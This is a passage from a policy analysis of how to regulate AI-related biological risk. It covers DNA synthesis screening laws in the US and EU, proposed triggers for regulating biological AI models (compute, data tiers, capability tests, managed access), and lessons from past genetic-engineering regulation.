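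They described the evidence on present-day biological risk from AI as "genuinely mixed", and wrote that the case for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI. They wanted suppliers to keep records of sequences so that investigators could trace a threat that had passed the first check, even if no single order had looked dangerous. S. 3741 does not expressly require such records. Commerce might add that requirement, since auditors can hardly judge past decisions without records, but it would be safer to state it clearly in the statute.

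The agreement is impressive, but the AI companies among the signatories would not have to screen anything. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* counts the small burden on AI development among the proposal's advantages. Support from the DNA industry is more telling, because DNA companies would bear the cost. The Office of Senator Cotton lists Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the bill's endorsers. But large suppliers that already screen would also gain from a law that imposed the same expense on their cheaper rivals. Mehta and Hopkins warn that regulation could entrench such companies, and suggest public standards and a competitive market in screening services so that small suppliers need not build their own systems.

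The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. In November, the bill and a bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, were both still pending. Like the FRONTIER Act, both will lapse if they do not pass before this Congress ends. NTI now wants the sponsors to combine them and pass a law early in the next Congress.

Since 2022, California has required its State University system to develop guidance on buying from suppliers with safeguards. In 2026, legislators in California and New York were considering broader screening requirements. S. 3741 has no clause displacing such state laws, so a supplier could face several sets of rules. Maryland's biotechnology industry raised this concern in 2021 when it opposed a state bill to certify suppliers, and the bill's sponsors withdrew it before a vote.

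### The European proposal

The European Commission proposed a biotechnology law in December 2025 that would also regulate suppliers directly. It would require businesses that make or sell synthetic nucleic acids in the European Union to screen orders and verify customers, and it covers benchtop machines. Member states would enforce it by auditing the suppliers that pose the most risk. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027.

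| Measure | Which buyers' orders it covers | How officials check suppliers | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US framework, 2024 | Those with federal life-science funding | Suppliers vouch for themselves | Tied to research funding |
| US policy, November 2026 | Those with federal life-science funding | NIST tests suppliers and their software | Loss of funding, for up to five years |
| S. 3741, pending | Anyone in the United States | Audits and random test orders | Up to $750,000, and loss of certification |
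| EU proposal, pending | Anyone buying in the EU market | Audits by member states | Up to 5 per cent of global revenue |

The European fine would rise with the supplier's revenue. A supplier with $400 million in annual revenue could owe $20 million, about 27 times the maximum in the American bill. For a very small supplier, the American maximum could be larger, though a court would not have to impose it.

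### Does screening make rules on models unnecessary?

The best argument for relying on screening is that it avoids nearly all the difficulty of defining a dangerous model. Users who remove the safeguards from a downloaded model still cannot remove a check that happens at another company. If screening caught every dangerous order everywhere, there would be much less reason to regulate design models.

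Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify, though some may screen without announcing it. ChinaTalk puts about 34 per cent of the world's suppliers in China, which has no national screening requirement, although large Chinese companies such as BGI have joined the industry consortium. Mehta and Hopkins think American law could still reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would want access to American buyers. That would be a large achievement for one national law, but it would not reduce the risk from the other half.

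Even advocates' goals for 2030 would leave a considerable gap in screening. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, wants more than 80 per cent of companies to screen orders and customers, and 90 per cent of suppliers to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If the second figure applied to the companies that screen, about 72 per cent of all companies would stop a dangerous order (0.8 × 0.9), and 28 per cent would not. The share of orders at risk would be smaller, since the biggest suppliers are the most likely to screen. Sentinel Bio also wants to keep attackers from learning which suppliers are lax. The federal funding policy makes this difficult because scientists need to know which suppliers are certified, so anyone can work out which are not. A law that covered every supplier would reduce the problem.

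Screening DNA orders also leaves other routes open. Gronvall notes that scientists can alter existing DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch, so she regards screening as one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Screening also doesn't affect what happens later in the laboratory, where a chatbot might help a novice work out why an experiment had failed. It therefore cannot replace a rule on general-purpose models, which addresses that kind of help.

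Screening looks like a better replacement for rules on biological design models, whose output is useless to an attacker until somebody makes it. But these models could weaken the screening. Most current systems flag sequences that resemble known threats, and Gammack warns that AI could redesign a sequence so that it keeps a dangerous function but no longer resembles one. Checks based on function would help, and NIST has been developing ways to measure how well screening tools perform them. NTI wants NIST to test the tools against AI-designed sequences too. Those tests will need to keep pace with new design models, so the people who run the screening have their own reason to want early notice of what the models can do.

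## Proposals for rules on biological models and data alone

DNA screening does not require examining the models that produce the designs, and none of the federal, state or European measures described so far regulates biological AI models as a class. Biden's executive order came closest, with its reporting threshold of 10^23 operations. *Deterrence by Resilience*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in August 2026, still recommends that the United States create a federal framework for advanced models with biological capabilities, which suggests that it does not yet have one. State legislatures and other countries are harder to be sure about, because a bill on protein models might attract little attention outside the field.

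A law on biological models alone would first have to define them. The Belfer Center distinguishes five kinds of AI system with important biological uses. Besides large language models, it lists biological foundation models such as Evo 2 and ESM3, which learn from biological sequences and can be adapted to many research tasks. Biological design tools such as AlphaFold 3 usually do one task or a narrow range of tasks. Science agents plan and carry out research, and autonomous laboratories connect AI to robots that run experiments. A rule on models trained with biological data would cover the foundation models and design tools, but it might miss an agent trained mostly on text that can still direct an experiment.

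### Compute or sensitive data

The policy article *AI and biosecurity* proposed a definition that a model could meet in two ways. A model would count if its developer used a very large amount of compute, such as more than 10^26 operations, and trained it on very large quantities of biological sequences or structures. A model trained with less compute would also count if it was trained on especially sensitive data that is not widely accessible, such as new data linking a virus's genes to its capacity for pandemic spread.

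No biological model has been trained with close to 10^26 operations, so for now nearly all the models covered would fall under the part about sensitive data. The compute part closes the executive order's loophole for mixed models because it depends on the amount of biological data, not its share. But a law would need figures for "very large quantities" of data and for the lower amount of compute, and the article gives neither.

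Under the article's proposal, a federal agency would review each covered model before release and could impose safety measures, such as requiring users to access the model through the developer's servers. Reviews would be fast and well funded, with a presumption in favour of openness, and would apply to private companies as well as grant recipients. Most academic groups would not have to do anything, because they never handle such data. The few that do would face publication delays in a field where being first matters.

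Because the rule would apply only to data that are "not widely accessible", once one laboratory published a sensitive dataset, other developers could train on it without a review. Much fine-tuning would also avoid review because it uses public data. Within weeks of the release of Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, other scientists had trained it further on viruses that infect humans, which its developers had deliberately left out of the training data. The scientists used a benign family of viruses, but many virus genomes are already public, so fine-tuning on a more dangerous family might not need a review either.

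A review before release also comes too late for models that people have already downloaded. Applying it abroad would depend on cooperation among fairly few countries. *AI and biosecurity* found that 83 per cent of 59 publications on biological models had an author in the United States, Britain, China or Germany. American authors contributed to 58 per cent of the publications and to 18 of the 20 models with the most training compute. A co-author in the United States does not necessarily bring a project under American law. The counts date from 2024, and the Chinese company ByteDance has since launched Protenix, a competitor to AlphaFold.

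### Controlling the data before anyone trains on it

Some of the same researchers now propose to regulate sensitive data directly. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues made the case in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, February 2026). Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues set out five tiers of data and the controls for each in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026). More than 100 researchers had already endorsed data controls in principle after a conference in 2025.

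Proponents argue that data are the scarcest ingredient in biological models. Code and computing power are easy to obtain, but measuring how a virus behaves takes money, skill and a laboratory. These models also depend heavily on their data. ESM3 and Evo 2 did worse on tasks involving viruses because their developers had left out virus data, and later retraining partly reversed this for Evo 2. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the National Academies expected biological tools to keep learning from large datasets.

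| Tier | What the data could teach a model | Main control on access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | None required |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics among animals | Accredited identity |
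| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural ones | Screening in advance |

The controls would apply only to newly created data, so the virus sequences in today's public databases would stay open. Officials would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because rapid sharing can save lives. Scientists with a legitimate purpose could still use restricted data. For data in the top two tiers, they would send their code to a trusted research environment, a secure computing system that releases only checked results.

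Bloomfield and colleagues propose that Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board of specialists to write the rules. Lead scientists would classify their own projects before collecting any data, and an institutional or regional committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The board would handle the most worrying experiments itself, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. They want the deadline and the right to appeal because researchers who request human genetic data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, can wait months and have almost no way to challenge a refusal. They also think the NIH should not police research it funds, though it could issue temporary rules if Congress were slow.

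They criticise existing research rules as unclear for asking scientists what is "reasonably anticipated", yet they define their own tiers 1 to 4 by what an AI system is "reasonably anticipated" to learn from the data. A scientist studying how a virus evades antibodies may not know before the experiment whether the results belong in tier 3 or tier 4. The board would have to replace such phrases with lists of virus families, measurements and quantities. That seems feasible, but it would be much of the work of writing the law.

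It is scientifically uncertain whether models need this kind of data. The tiers assume that a model learns dangerous traits mainly from measurements of those traits, but some models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the scheme if large models can generalise from such limited data. The Belfer Center warns that models can often infer harmful information from related material even when developers exclude particular sequences.

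The secure environments would be the main expense for academic developers. Existing ones, such as OpenSAFELY for English health records, show that many researchers can work this way, but they were not built for large AI training runs. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform, with usage fees covering later running costs. They also want the platform to prevent developers from taking out the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. This restriction could matter more than the fees to a university that normally publishes its models.

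Unlike a review before release, data controls can affect models that are already public. Nobody can recall the copies of Evo 2, but people who want to retrain it on new measurements of dangerous traits would need access to those measurements. This could make open publication easier to defend. The advantage disappears if a laboratory in another country publishes similar measurements, so Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the scheme can last only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules.

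The proposal would do little about chatbots that coach novices. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, who worked on both data papers, said the concern was not off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Those models can explain why an experiment failed without being trained on restricted data.

### Triggers based on what a model can do

A law could instead apply to any model with certain dangerous abilities, regardless of how its developer trained it. Researchers have begun to list such "capabilities of concern", which include predicting or generating more transmissible variants of a pandemic pathogen. Such a law could cover a small model that had gained a dangerous ability from ordinary data, and exempt a large harmless one.

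Building a dangerous design to see whether it works could be hazardous, so *AI and biosecurity* suggests testing proxies. For example, evaluators could test whether AI-controlled robots can make a harmless pathogen without human help, and set a threshold for the share of steps the system automates.

Another safe approach, which does not require anyone to make a new variant, is to hide known results from a model and see whether it can predict them. The researchers who retrained Evo 2 did something like this with virus sequences they had held back from training. But success shows only that a model can recover what nature has already produced, and the model may still be poor at inventing something new. Proxy tests like this one could therefore lead officials to restrict a useful model or clear a dangerous one.

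A law with a capability trigger also needs a way to decide which models to test. Suppose there are 1,000 biological tools, of which ten are dangerous, and a test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous tools but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Testing everything would flag nine dangerous tools and about 50 harmless ones. Suppose officials instead use training data to narrow the field to 100 tools, including nine of the ten dangerous ones. The same test would then flag about eight dangerous tools and five harmless ones. Filtering first would miss roughly one more dangerous tool, but 900 fewer tools would need testing and about 45 fewer harmless ones would be flagged.

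*AI and biosecurity* proposes that an agency choose which models to evaluate based on their compute and data, then use the results to decide whether to restrict those models. Officials would set the thresholds in advance, with advice from specialists in machine learning, infectious disease, ethics and biosecurity.

Once automated tests exist, they could keep costs low for universities. Costs would be much higher if developers had to design the tests themselves, because most of them are not biosecurity specialists. Evaluators could also test published and foreign models if they could download them. No agency could withdraw the copies already in circulation, but DNA suppliers might learn from the test results what to prepare for.

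### Access for verified users

Under managed access, only people who prove who they are and why they need a risky tool can use it. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes stricter access for riskier tools, and advises developers on how to rate a tool's risk, judge whether a user is legitimate and verify their identity. A developer that controls access can also monitor how people use the tool.

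Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose three tiers of customer checks, modelled on those banks use against money laundering. They argue that filters on a biological tool's inputs or outputs work badly because nobody can reliably predict what a new biological sequence will do. Checking whether a user works at a real laboratory is easier than checking whether an unfamiliar protein is dangerous. Filtering is somewhat easier for a chatbot's developer because requests in plain language often reveal their purpose, though Anthropic also relies on verification for its less restricted models.

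NTI addresses its framework to developers and others in the field, so for now each developer decides whether to adopt it. A law could require managed access and set common criteria. Without one, a cautious developer may lose users to a more permissive competitor, as DNA suppliers that screen their orders have found.

Academic developers would have to change how they release models. A laboratory can post its model's weights online at almost no cost, but under managed access somebody has to run servers and check applicants for as long as people use the model. Scientists also object to restricted access on principle. When Google DeepMind restricted access to AlphaFold 3 in 2024, scientific leaders criticised the decision in an open letter, and the company released the code and weights within six months, according to the Belfer Center. The objection was reasonable, since other scientists need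 to examine a model to check the results. But the episode shows how hard it would be for a university to keep a model closed if nobody required it to.

Verification can also exclude legitimate users. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, is planning managed access for its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, an AI system that combines data and tools from many sources. CEPI identifies access for responsible users worldwide as a key challenge, and discussed it at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026. A scientist at a small institute in a poor country may have a good reason to use the system but few of the credentials that an American university can supply. CEPI's answer is to define clear, objective criteria in advance.

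No access criteria would exclude every dangerous user. The Belfer Center cites the 2001 anthrax letters as an example of the harm a single insider with laboratory access can do, and such a person would probably have passed an identity check. Logs might help investigators afterwards. Managed access also does not restrict tools already public. The Belfer Center describes RoseTTAFold All-Atom, which anyone can download, as an equivalent of AlphaFold 3, so restricting AlphaFold alone would inconvenience honest users and do little to stop dangerous ones.

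### One university model under four rules

Suppose a university group trains a protein model with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of public protein sequences. By the formula given earlier, training takes 9 × 10^21 operations, about 1/11,000 of 10^26. A private foundation then pays the group to measure how variants of one protein from a human respiratory virus escape antibodies, to help vaccine designers. The group makes a second version of the model using these measurements and wants to publish the weights of both versions.

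| Rule | Version trained on public sequences | Version with the new virus measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Compute or sensitive data | Exempt | Federal review before release, if the compute minimum is low enough |
| Data tiers | Free to publish | Training in a secure environment, and probably no published weights |
| Capability trigger | Depends on the test | Depends on the test, but more likely to be covered |
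| Managed access | Probably open to everyone | Verified users only, if the developer or a regulator rates it as risky |

The timing would also differ. Under the data tiers, the group would have to classify the project before it measured anything, whereas a federal review would come after it had spent the foundation's money, when a refusal would be more painful. The disadvantage of deciding early is that nobody could yet know whether the measurements would give the model any dangerous capabilities.

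Of the four, only a capability trigger could cover the version trained on public sequences without someone first deciding that it looked risky. That would be valuable if sequences alone could teach a model dangerous skills, but otherwise the university would have paid to test a harmless model.

The foundation's funding would not matter under a statute that covered everyone, but it could if the NIH issued temporary rules for its grantees, as Bloomfield and colleagues suggest, because a university without NIH grants might be exempt. If the group had published both versions before any law took effect, none of the four rules could undo the release, though the data tiers would still apply to the next set of measurements.

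### What the Belfer Center recommends

The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*, a study led by Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, recommends several of these approaches. It argues that a country deters biological attacks partly by being able to limit the damage, so the study gives as much attention to detecting outbreaks and developing treatments as to AI.

For models, it proposes a federal framework covering advanced AI and autonomous laboratories that exceed set thresholds for compute and biological capability, "independently or when combined". Developers of high-risk systems would have to test them for biological dangers before deployment, monitor misuse afterwards and report incidents. A federal body such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models, would set the testing standards.

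The phrase about combinations addresses a gap in the laws and bills described earlier, most of which start from a single model. A general-purpose agent and a protein-design tool could fall under the framework together even if neither did alone. But the effect on a small biological model depends on whether a system must exceed both thresholds or only one. If it had to exceed both, the university's model would be exempt because of its low compute, however dangerous it was. If exceeding either were enough, officials would need to decide which of many small models to test. The study's executive summary does not specify which rule would apply or suggest any figures.

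The study recommends a dedicated federal office for data, access controls based on sensitivity, and more disclosure by developers about the biological data they train on. That disclosure would help in choosing which models to test. The plan resembles the data tiers, but it uses a government office, while Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent board.

For biological tools and laboratories, the study proposes requiring DNA suppliers to screen customers and judge sequences by their function. It also proposes customer checks for benchtop DNA synthesisers, technical blocks on dangerous sequences, and safety rules for all laboratories. The safety rules would cover cloud laboratories, where clients design an experiment online and automated equipment carries it out. Without such rules, a cloud laboratory could do the hands-on work for a customer who lacked the skill.

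The study proposes pairing these duties with rewards for organisations that accept independent audits and rigorous testing, including tax credits, preference in government purchasing and some protection from liability. Most of these would offer little incentive to a university laboratory, which pays little tax and sells nothing to the government. The study's recommendation to make biosecurity compliance a condition of federal research funding would have more effect on such laboratories.

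### The bills that OpenAI endorsed

On 15 September 2026 OpenAI endorsed three bipartisan bills on biological data. The company said the bills would help prevent AI models from accelerating the threat of biological weapons and synthetic viruses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*. None of the bills would require an AI developer to test a model, restrict access to it or report anything about it.

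The largest proposal is the *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in the U.S. Senate in June. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would pay a national laboratory to build a single point of entry to biological data, especially from federally funded research, in a form suitable for training AI. A first version would be due within two years, and an expanded version open to American researchers within five. The bill authorises $500 million over five years.

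The bill would improve safety mainly by requiring tiered access controls, with limits on access by hostile countries and by countries that do not share their own data. An outside body would regularly assess the system's security. The bill does not specify which data belong in which tier, but the tiers proposed by Bloomfield and colleagues could fill that gap. Only one of the advisory board's 12 members must be an expert on biosecurity research. The controls would protect only data that people reach through the new system, so a private laboratory could still publish its own data.

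The U.S. Senate's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* (2026) would give NIST two years to write standards for biological datasets from certain federally funded research. Funding agencies would then require the researchers to produce data that AI developers can readily use, and would have to give them enough money to do so. Agencies could publish the results in a public database.

This partly conflicts with the idea of restricting sensitive data. If a federal agency instead of a foundation had funded the university's virus measurements, the researchers might have had to format them for AI training. The bill does provide for cybersecurity frameworks, and the director of NIST could decide that a particular dataset is not "artificial intelligence-ready" even if it meets the definition. The director might use that discretion to hold back hazardous data, but the bill does not mention or require this.

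The House Science Committee advanced the third bill, the SCALE Biology Act, on 21 July, according to AIP's *Standards and Calibration for American Leadership in Engineering Biology (SCALE Biology) Act* (2026). As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Standards and Calibration for American Leadership in Engineering Biology Act* (2026) would set up a NIST research programme on biological measurement and authorise $348 million over five years. The programme would support voluntary technical standards, including some on biosafety and biosecurity. NIST would also identify where new biotechnologies need standards, standard assessments or other forms of governance, which could eventually lead to better tests of biological models.

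OpenAI's case for the bills is that better data and standards would make it possible to track how models' abilities and biological risks change. Richard Johnson, who leads its work on reducing national security risks, made this argument, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Új fronton lépett az OpenAI* (2026). It is plausible, since the lack of agreed tests is one of the main obstacles to a capability rule. But the same data would help developers build more capable biological models, and the bills leave later laws to decide what should happen when a test finds a dangerous model.

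OpenAI also endorsed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent evaluators, which would not cover a model like the university's.

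## Genetic engineering: existing sector laws or a new general one

After scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s, governments had to decide whether the technique needed its own law. McChesney and Adler (1983), in *Biotechnology Released From the Lab*, described a choice much like the current one over AI, between protecting the environment through existing statutes and passing a comprehensive law on genetic engineering. The United States relied on existing statutes, and Europe wrote a new law.

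### Research guidelines tied to federal money

The first American rules came from a funding agency, the NIH. In June 1976 its director, Donald Fredrickson, issued guidelines for research on recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, such as a sealed laboratory, and of biological containment, such as a host organism too weak to survive outside. For the time being, they also prohibited releasing engineered organisms into the environment. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, Fredrickson issued the guidelines before the NIH had finished studying their environmental impact because he thought it most urgent to let research proceed.

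The guidelines applied to NIH's own laboratories, grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). Other federal agencies later agreed to impose them on the researchers they funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Companies spending their own money did not have to follow the guidelines. Two senators urged President Gerald Ford to find ways to extend them to everyone, and a federal committee recommended legislation in 1977, but Congress never passed any. Some states and cities wrote their own rules.

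Many companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, but it is hard to establish how fully, because the NIH had little power over firms it did not fund. Companies probably had their own reasons to cooperate, since a firm developing a drug would eventually need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and a record of careless research could have hurt its application. Developers of biological AI models usually need no such approval, so the voluntary compliance of the 1970s may be a poor guide to what they would do.

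The NIH relaxed the guidelines many times over the following decade as scientists learned more about the risks, without having to ask Congress.

### The Coordinated Framework

By the mid-1980s, companies wanted to sell genetically engineered products and test engineered organisms outdoors. A White House working group examined the existing laws and concluded that they were mostly adequate. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) gives two reasons for not seeking a new statute. Existing laws could protect the public sooner and give companies more certainty than a new one, and no single law seemed able to cover products with so many different uses.

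The framework therefore divided products among agencies according to their use. The FDA oversaw most foods, human drugs and animal drugs. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated microbes used as pesticides, and used a law on toxic chemicals to review many other engineered microbes. The Department of Agriculture oversaw plants, animal vaccines and organisms that might harm plants. When several agencies were responsible for a product, the framework named one to lead.

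Officials called this approach product-based, meaning that an agency should look at what a product is and what risks it poses, whatever technique the developer used. A process-based rule instead applies because of the technique. The framework was not fully product-based, because it singled out microbes that scientists had deliberately made by combining genetic material from different genera (groups of related species). How a developer made a microbe therefore still affected which reviews it needed.

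Companies had worried about overlapping regulations and welcomed the framework, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Biotech companies \`flash a thumbs-up' on US guidelines*. A critic called the new rules rubber stamps. Fogleman (1987), in *Regulating Science*, objected that the old laws were designed for finished products, not research. That objection was largely right, because the framework still offered little more than voluntary review for contained research without federal funding. The gap left by the 1976 guidelines therefore remained ten years later.

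### Crops and the plant-pest trigger

The Department of Agriculture's rule shows that an old definition can fit a new technology badly. The department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) wrote the rule in 1987 under laws against plant pests, which are organisms that can injure plants or cause disease in them. An engineered maize plant is not obviously a pest, so APHIS brought such crops under the law by presuming that a plant made using a pest might be one.

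That rule, with some amendments, is in force again. According to USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), an engineered organism is a "regulated article" if a plant pest supplied the genetic material, received it or was used to transfer it. APHIS can also regulate an organism it has other reason to believe is a pest. In 1987 the rule covered most engineered plants, because the usual method relied on *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants and naturally transfers DNA into their cells.

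Another method shoots metal particles coated with DNA into plant cells. Suppose two companies put the same gene into the same crop, one using the bacterium and the other using particles, and neither uses any other material from a plant pest. The first company needs permission from APHIS to move or plant the crop, but the second usually does not, even though the plants may be nearly identical.

A developer can petition APHIS to release a crop from the rule, but must show that the crop poses no plant-pest risk. In August 2026 the agency deregulated an American chestnut engineered to tolerate a fungal disease, according to The National Law Review's *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance* (2026). In October it deregulated an ornamental flower, according to Bergeson's *APHIS Deregulates African Marigold Engineered to Produce Red Flowers* (2026).

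The USDA is considering a petition to deregulate a soybean that makes cow's milk proteins. Legal 500's *USDA Seeks Public Comment On Petition To Deregulate MF1786-1 Soybean* (2026) explains that the developer used *Agrobacterium* with its tumour-causing sequences removed. In a draft assessment, APHIS found the soybean unlikely to pose a greater pest risk than ordinary varieties. Milk allergy is the more obvious concern, but that is a question for the FDA. The FDA's consultation on foods from engineered plants is voluntary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026), though selling unsafe food is illegal whether or not a company consults the agency.

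The rule also does not cover some plants that might deserve attention. For example, a developer could make an ornamental grass more invasive without using any plant-pest material. APHIS has separate rules on noxious weeds, but they list whole species or other botanical groups, so they would cover the engineered grass only if they also covered the ordinary kind. In 2017 the agency warned that potentially harmful plants could escape regulation this way.

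### Animals reviewed as drugs

The FDA had to stretch its definitions further. American law defines a drug partly as something intended to affect the structure or function of the human or animal body. The agency treats the altered DNA in an engineered animal as a drug, so the developer must show that the alteration is safe for the animal and for anyone who eats it.

This gave engineered animals a demanding review without a new statute, but the process was slow. The developer of a fast-growing salmon began working with the FDA in 1995 and won approval in 2015. Much of the public concern was that the fish might escape and compete with wild salmon, a risk that drug reviewers do not normally consider. In 2020 a federal court found that the FDA had not adequately examined the consequences of an escape. The agency had expertise in animal health and food safety, but the most contested question was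 about ecology.

The FDA has also chosen not to use this power. In 2003 it let a company sell fluorescent aquarium fish without a formal review, reasoning that nobody would eat them and that they posed no greater environmental threat than ordinary aquarium fish. That was probably sensible for a harmless pet, but it shows that whether a product gets reviewed can depend on whether an agency considers it its responsibility.

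### A rewrite that lasted four and a half years

APHIS began trying to modernise its crop rule in 2004. The Plant Protection Act of 2000 had combined the agency's powers over pests and weeds, and government auditors urged APHIS to use both for engineered plants. It proposed a new rule in 2008, received more than 88,000 comments and withdrew the proposal in 2015. It withdrew another in 2017, after commenters said the rule would hinder innovation.

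APHIS finally completed a rule, called SECURE, in May 2020. It based coverage mainly on a plant's trait and how the trait worked, instead of on whether developers had used a plant pest to make the plant. The rule exempted plants that conventional breeding could have produced, and plants with a combination of species, trait and biological mechanism that the agency had already cleared. Reviews under the rule took about 41 days on average. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, an advocacy group, complained that most engineered and edited plants would escape oversight.

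Farming and food-safety groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 a federal judge in California struck down the rule because APHIS had not properly explained two of its decisions. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024), the agency had argued for years that its engineered-plant rule should cover weeds, then left them out without addressing its own earlier concerns. It had also justified the exemption for conventional breeding with a 1989 study, without acknowledging a 2002 National Academy of Sciences study that rejected the earlier study's assumption.

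The ruling did not find product-based regulation unlawful. The judge accepted the exemption for plants that matched a cleared combination, because APHIS had acknowledged contrary evidence and explained why its experience led it to disagree. He also found that the law did not require the agency to add weeds to the rule. A better-explained version of the rule might survive a court challenge.

The ruling applied only to the future. At least 99 plants had already received exemptions, and the judge thought reversing them would cause chaos. The older rule took effect again for everything else, so a newly developed plant could need a petition even if APHIS had exempted a similar one a year earlier.

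A replacement has been slow to arrive. In May 2026 the department asked the public whether it should keep distinguishing between engineered and conventional organisms, and whether its general plant-pest rules could replace the dedicated one. It argued that decades of reviews had revealed no materially different risks in engineered plants and microbes. The Weed Science Society of America's comment, *Request for information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), recommends keeping the dedicated rule until the general rules have a comparable, science-based review process. Duane Morris' *Milk-Protein Soybeans And Fern-Derived Insect Resistance* (2026) describes developers still filing petitions under the old system in November.

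Existing laws gave the United States a working system almost at once, but APHIS spent sixteen years trying to update its part. Hopkins's advice to put compute figures in regulations depends on an agency being willing to act and able to defend its reasons in court.

### Europe's process-based law

European law has treated genetic engineering as a category of its own since 1990. It covers organisms whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. Developers need a risk assessment and an authorisation before they can sell such an organism, whatever its intended use. The invasive grass that the American rules might not cover would need an authorisation in Europe.

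The disadvantage is that the law can treat very similar plants differently. For decades breeders have used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations, and European law exempts plants made this way because of their long safety record. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover newer gene-editing methods. A plant with one small, deliberate change therefore needed an authorisation that a plant with many random changes did not.

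On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament adopted a regulation on "new genomic techniques" (NGTs) that relaxes the EU's rules for some edited plants. WAM's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* (2026) describes it as a shift towards judging plants by their final genetics. The regulation creates two categories. NGT-1 plants have a limited number and type of changes that could also have come from conventional breeding. Once officials verify that a plant qualifies, they will treat it much like a conventional one. NGT-2 plants have more extensive changes and stay under the existing rules.

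Two exceptions limit the shift. Plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot be NGT-1, even if breeding could have produced the same change. How a breeder made a plant will also still matter to some buyers. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* reports that seed bags must carry an NGT-1 label and that organic farmers may not use edited plants. The regulation enters into force 20 days after official publication and applies two years later, so the older rules will govern edited plants until at least July 2028.

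The table applies the four sets of rules to hypothetical crops. The American columns cover only the Department of Agriculture's rule on engineered plants, and other agencies may have their own requirements.

| Crop | US rule now in force | US rule of 2020 | EU rules now in force | New EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small edit that breeding could have produced, made without plant-pest material | Usually not covered | Exempt | Authorisation needed | Like a conventional plant, once verified |
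| The same kind of edit, but to tolerate a herbicide | Usually not covered | Exempt | Authorisation needed | Authorisation needed |
| Gene from an unrelated species, carried by a plant-pest bacterium | Covered until APHIS grants a petition | Review, unless APHIS had cleared a match | Authorisation needed | Authorisation needed |
| The same gene, inserted without plant-pest material | Usually not covered | Review, unless APHIS had cleared a match | Authorisation needed | Authorisation needed |

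Of the four, only the current American rule treats the last two crops differently. Only the new EU rules treat the first two differently, because legislators wanted closer control over particular traits.

### What carries over to AI

Training compute is a process-based trigger because it measures how a developer made a model, not what the model can do. Like the plant-pest trigger, it worked reasonably well for the methods in use when officials chose it. The plant-pest trigger became less reliable as breeders adopted other techniques, and compute thresholds may become less reliable as developers find ways to train capable models with less compute.

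Process can still be a useful trigger. The 2002 National Academy study concluded that genetic engineering created no new categories of risk compared with conventional breeding, yet called it a "useful and justifiable regulatory trigger". These positions are compatible because regulators cannot judge a product's traits until somebody has told them about it. They can use the technique to decide which developers must answer questions, then use the answers to decide which products need restrictions. Heim and Koessler give compute much the same limited role.

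The case for relying on existing agencies is weaker for AI models than it was for crops. The Coordinated Framework worked as well as it did because most engineered products were foods, drugs, pesticides or plants, which already had regulators, whereas a protein-design model fits none of these categories. The FDA can review a drug that a company designed with the model, but an attacker who used it to design a pathogen would not submit the pathogen for review. Existing agencies are better placed to regulate the physical steps, such as DNA orders and laboratory work. A general law would not necessarily close the gap, since the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model may exclude protein-design models.

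Genetic engineering rules also dealt mainly with accidents. A seed company wants to sell its crop openly, so it has a reason to cooperate with the agency that can block the sale. Biological-risk rules for AI have to deal with users who hide what they are doing.

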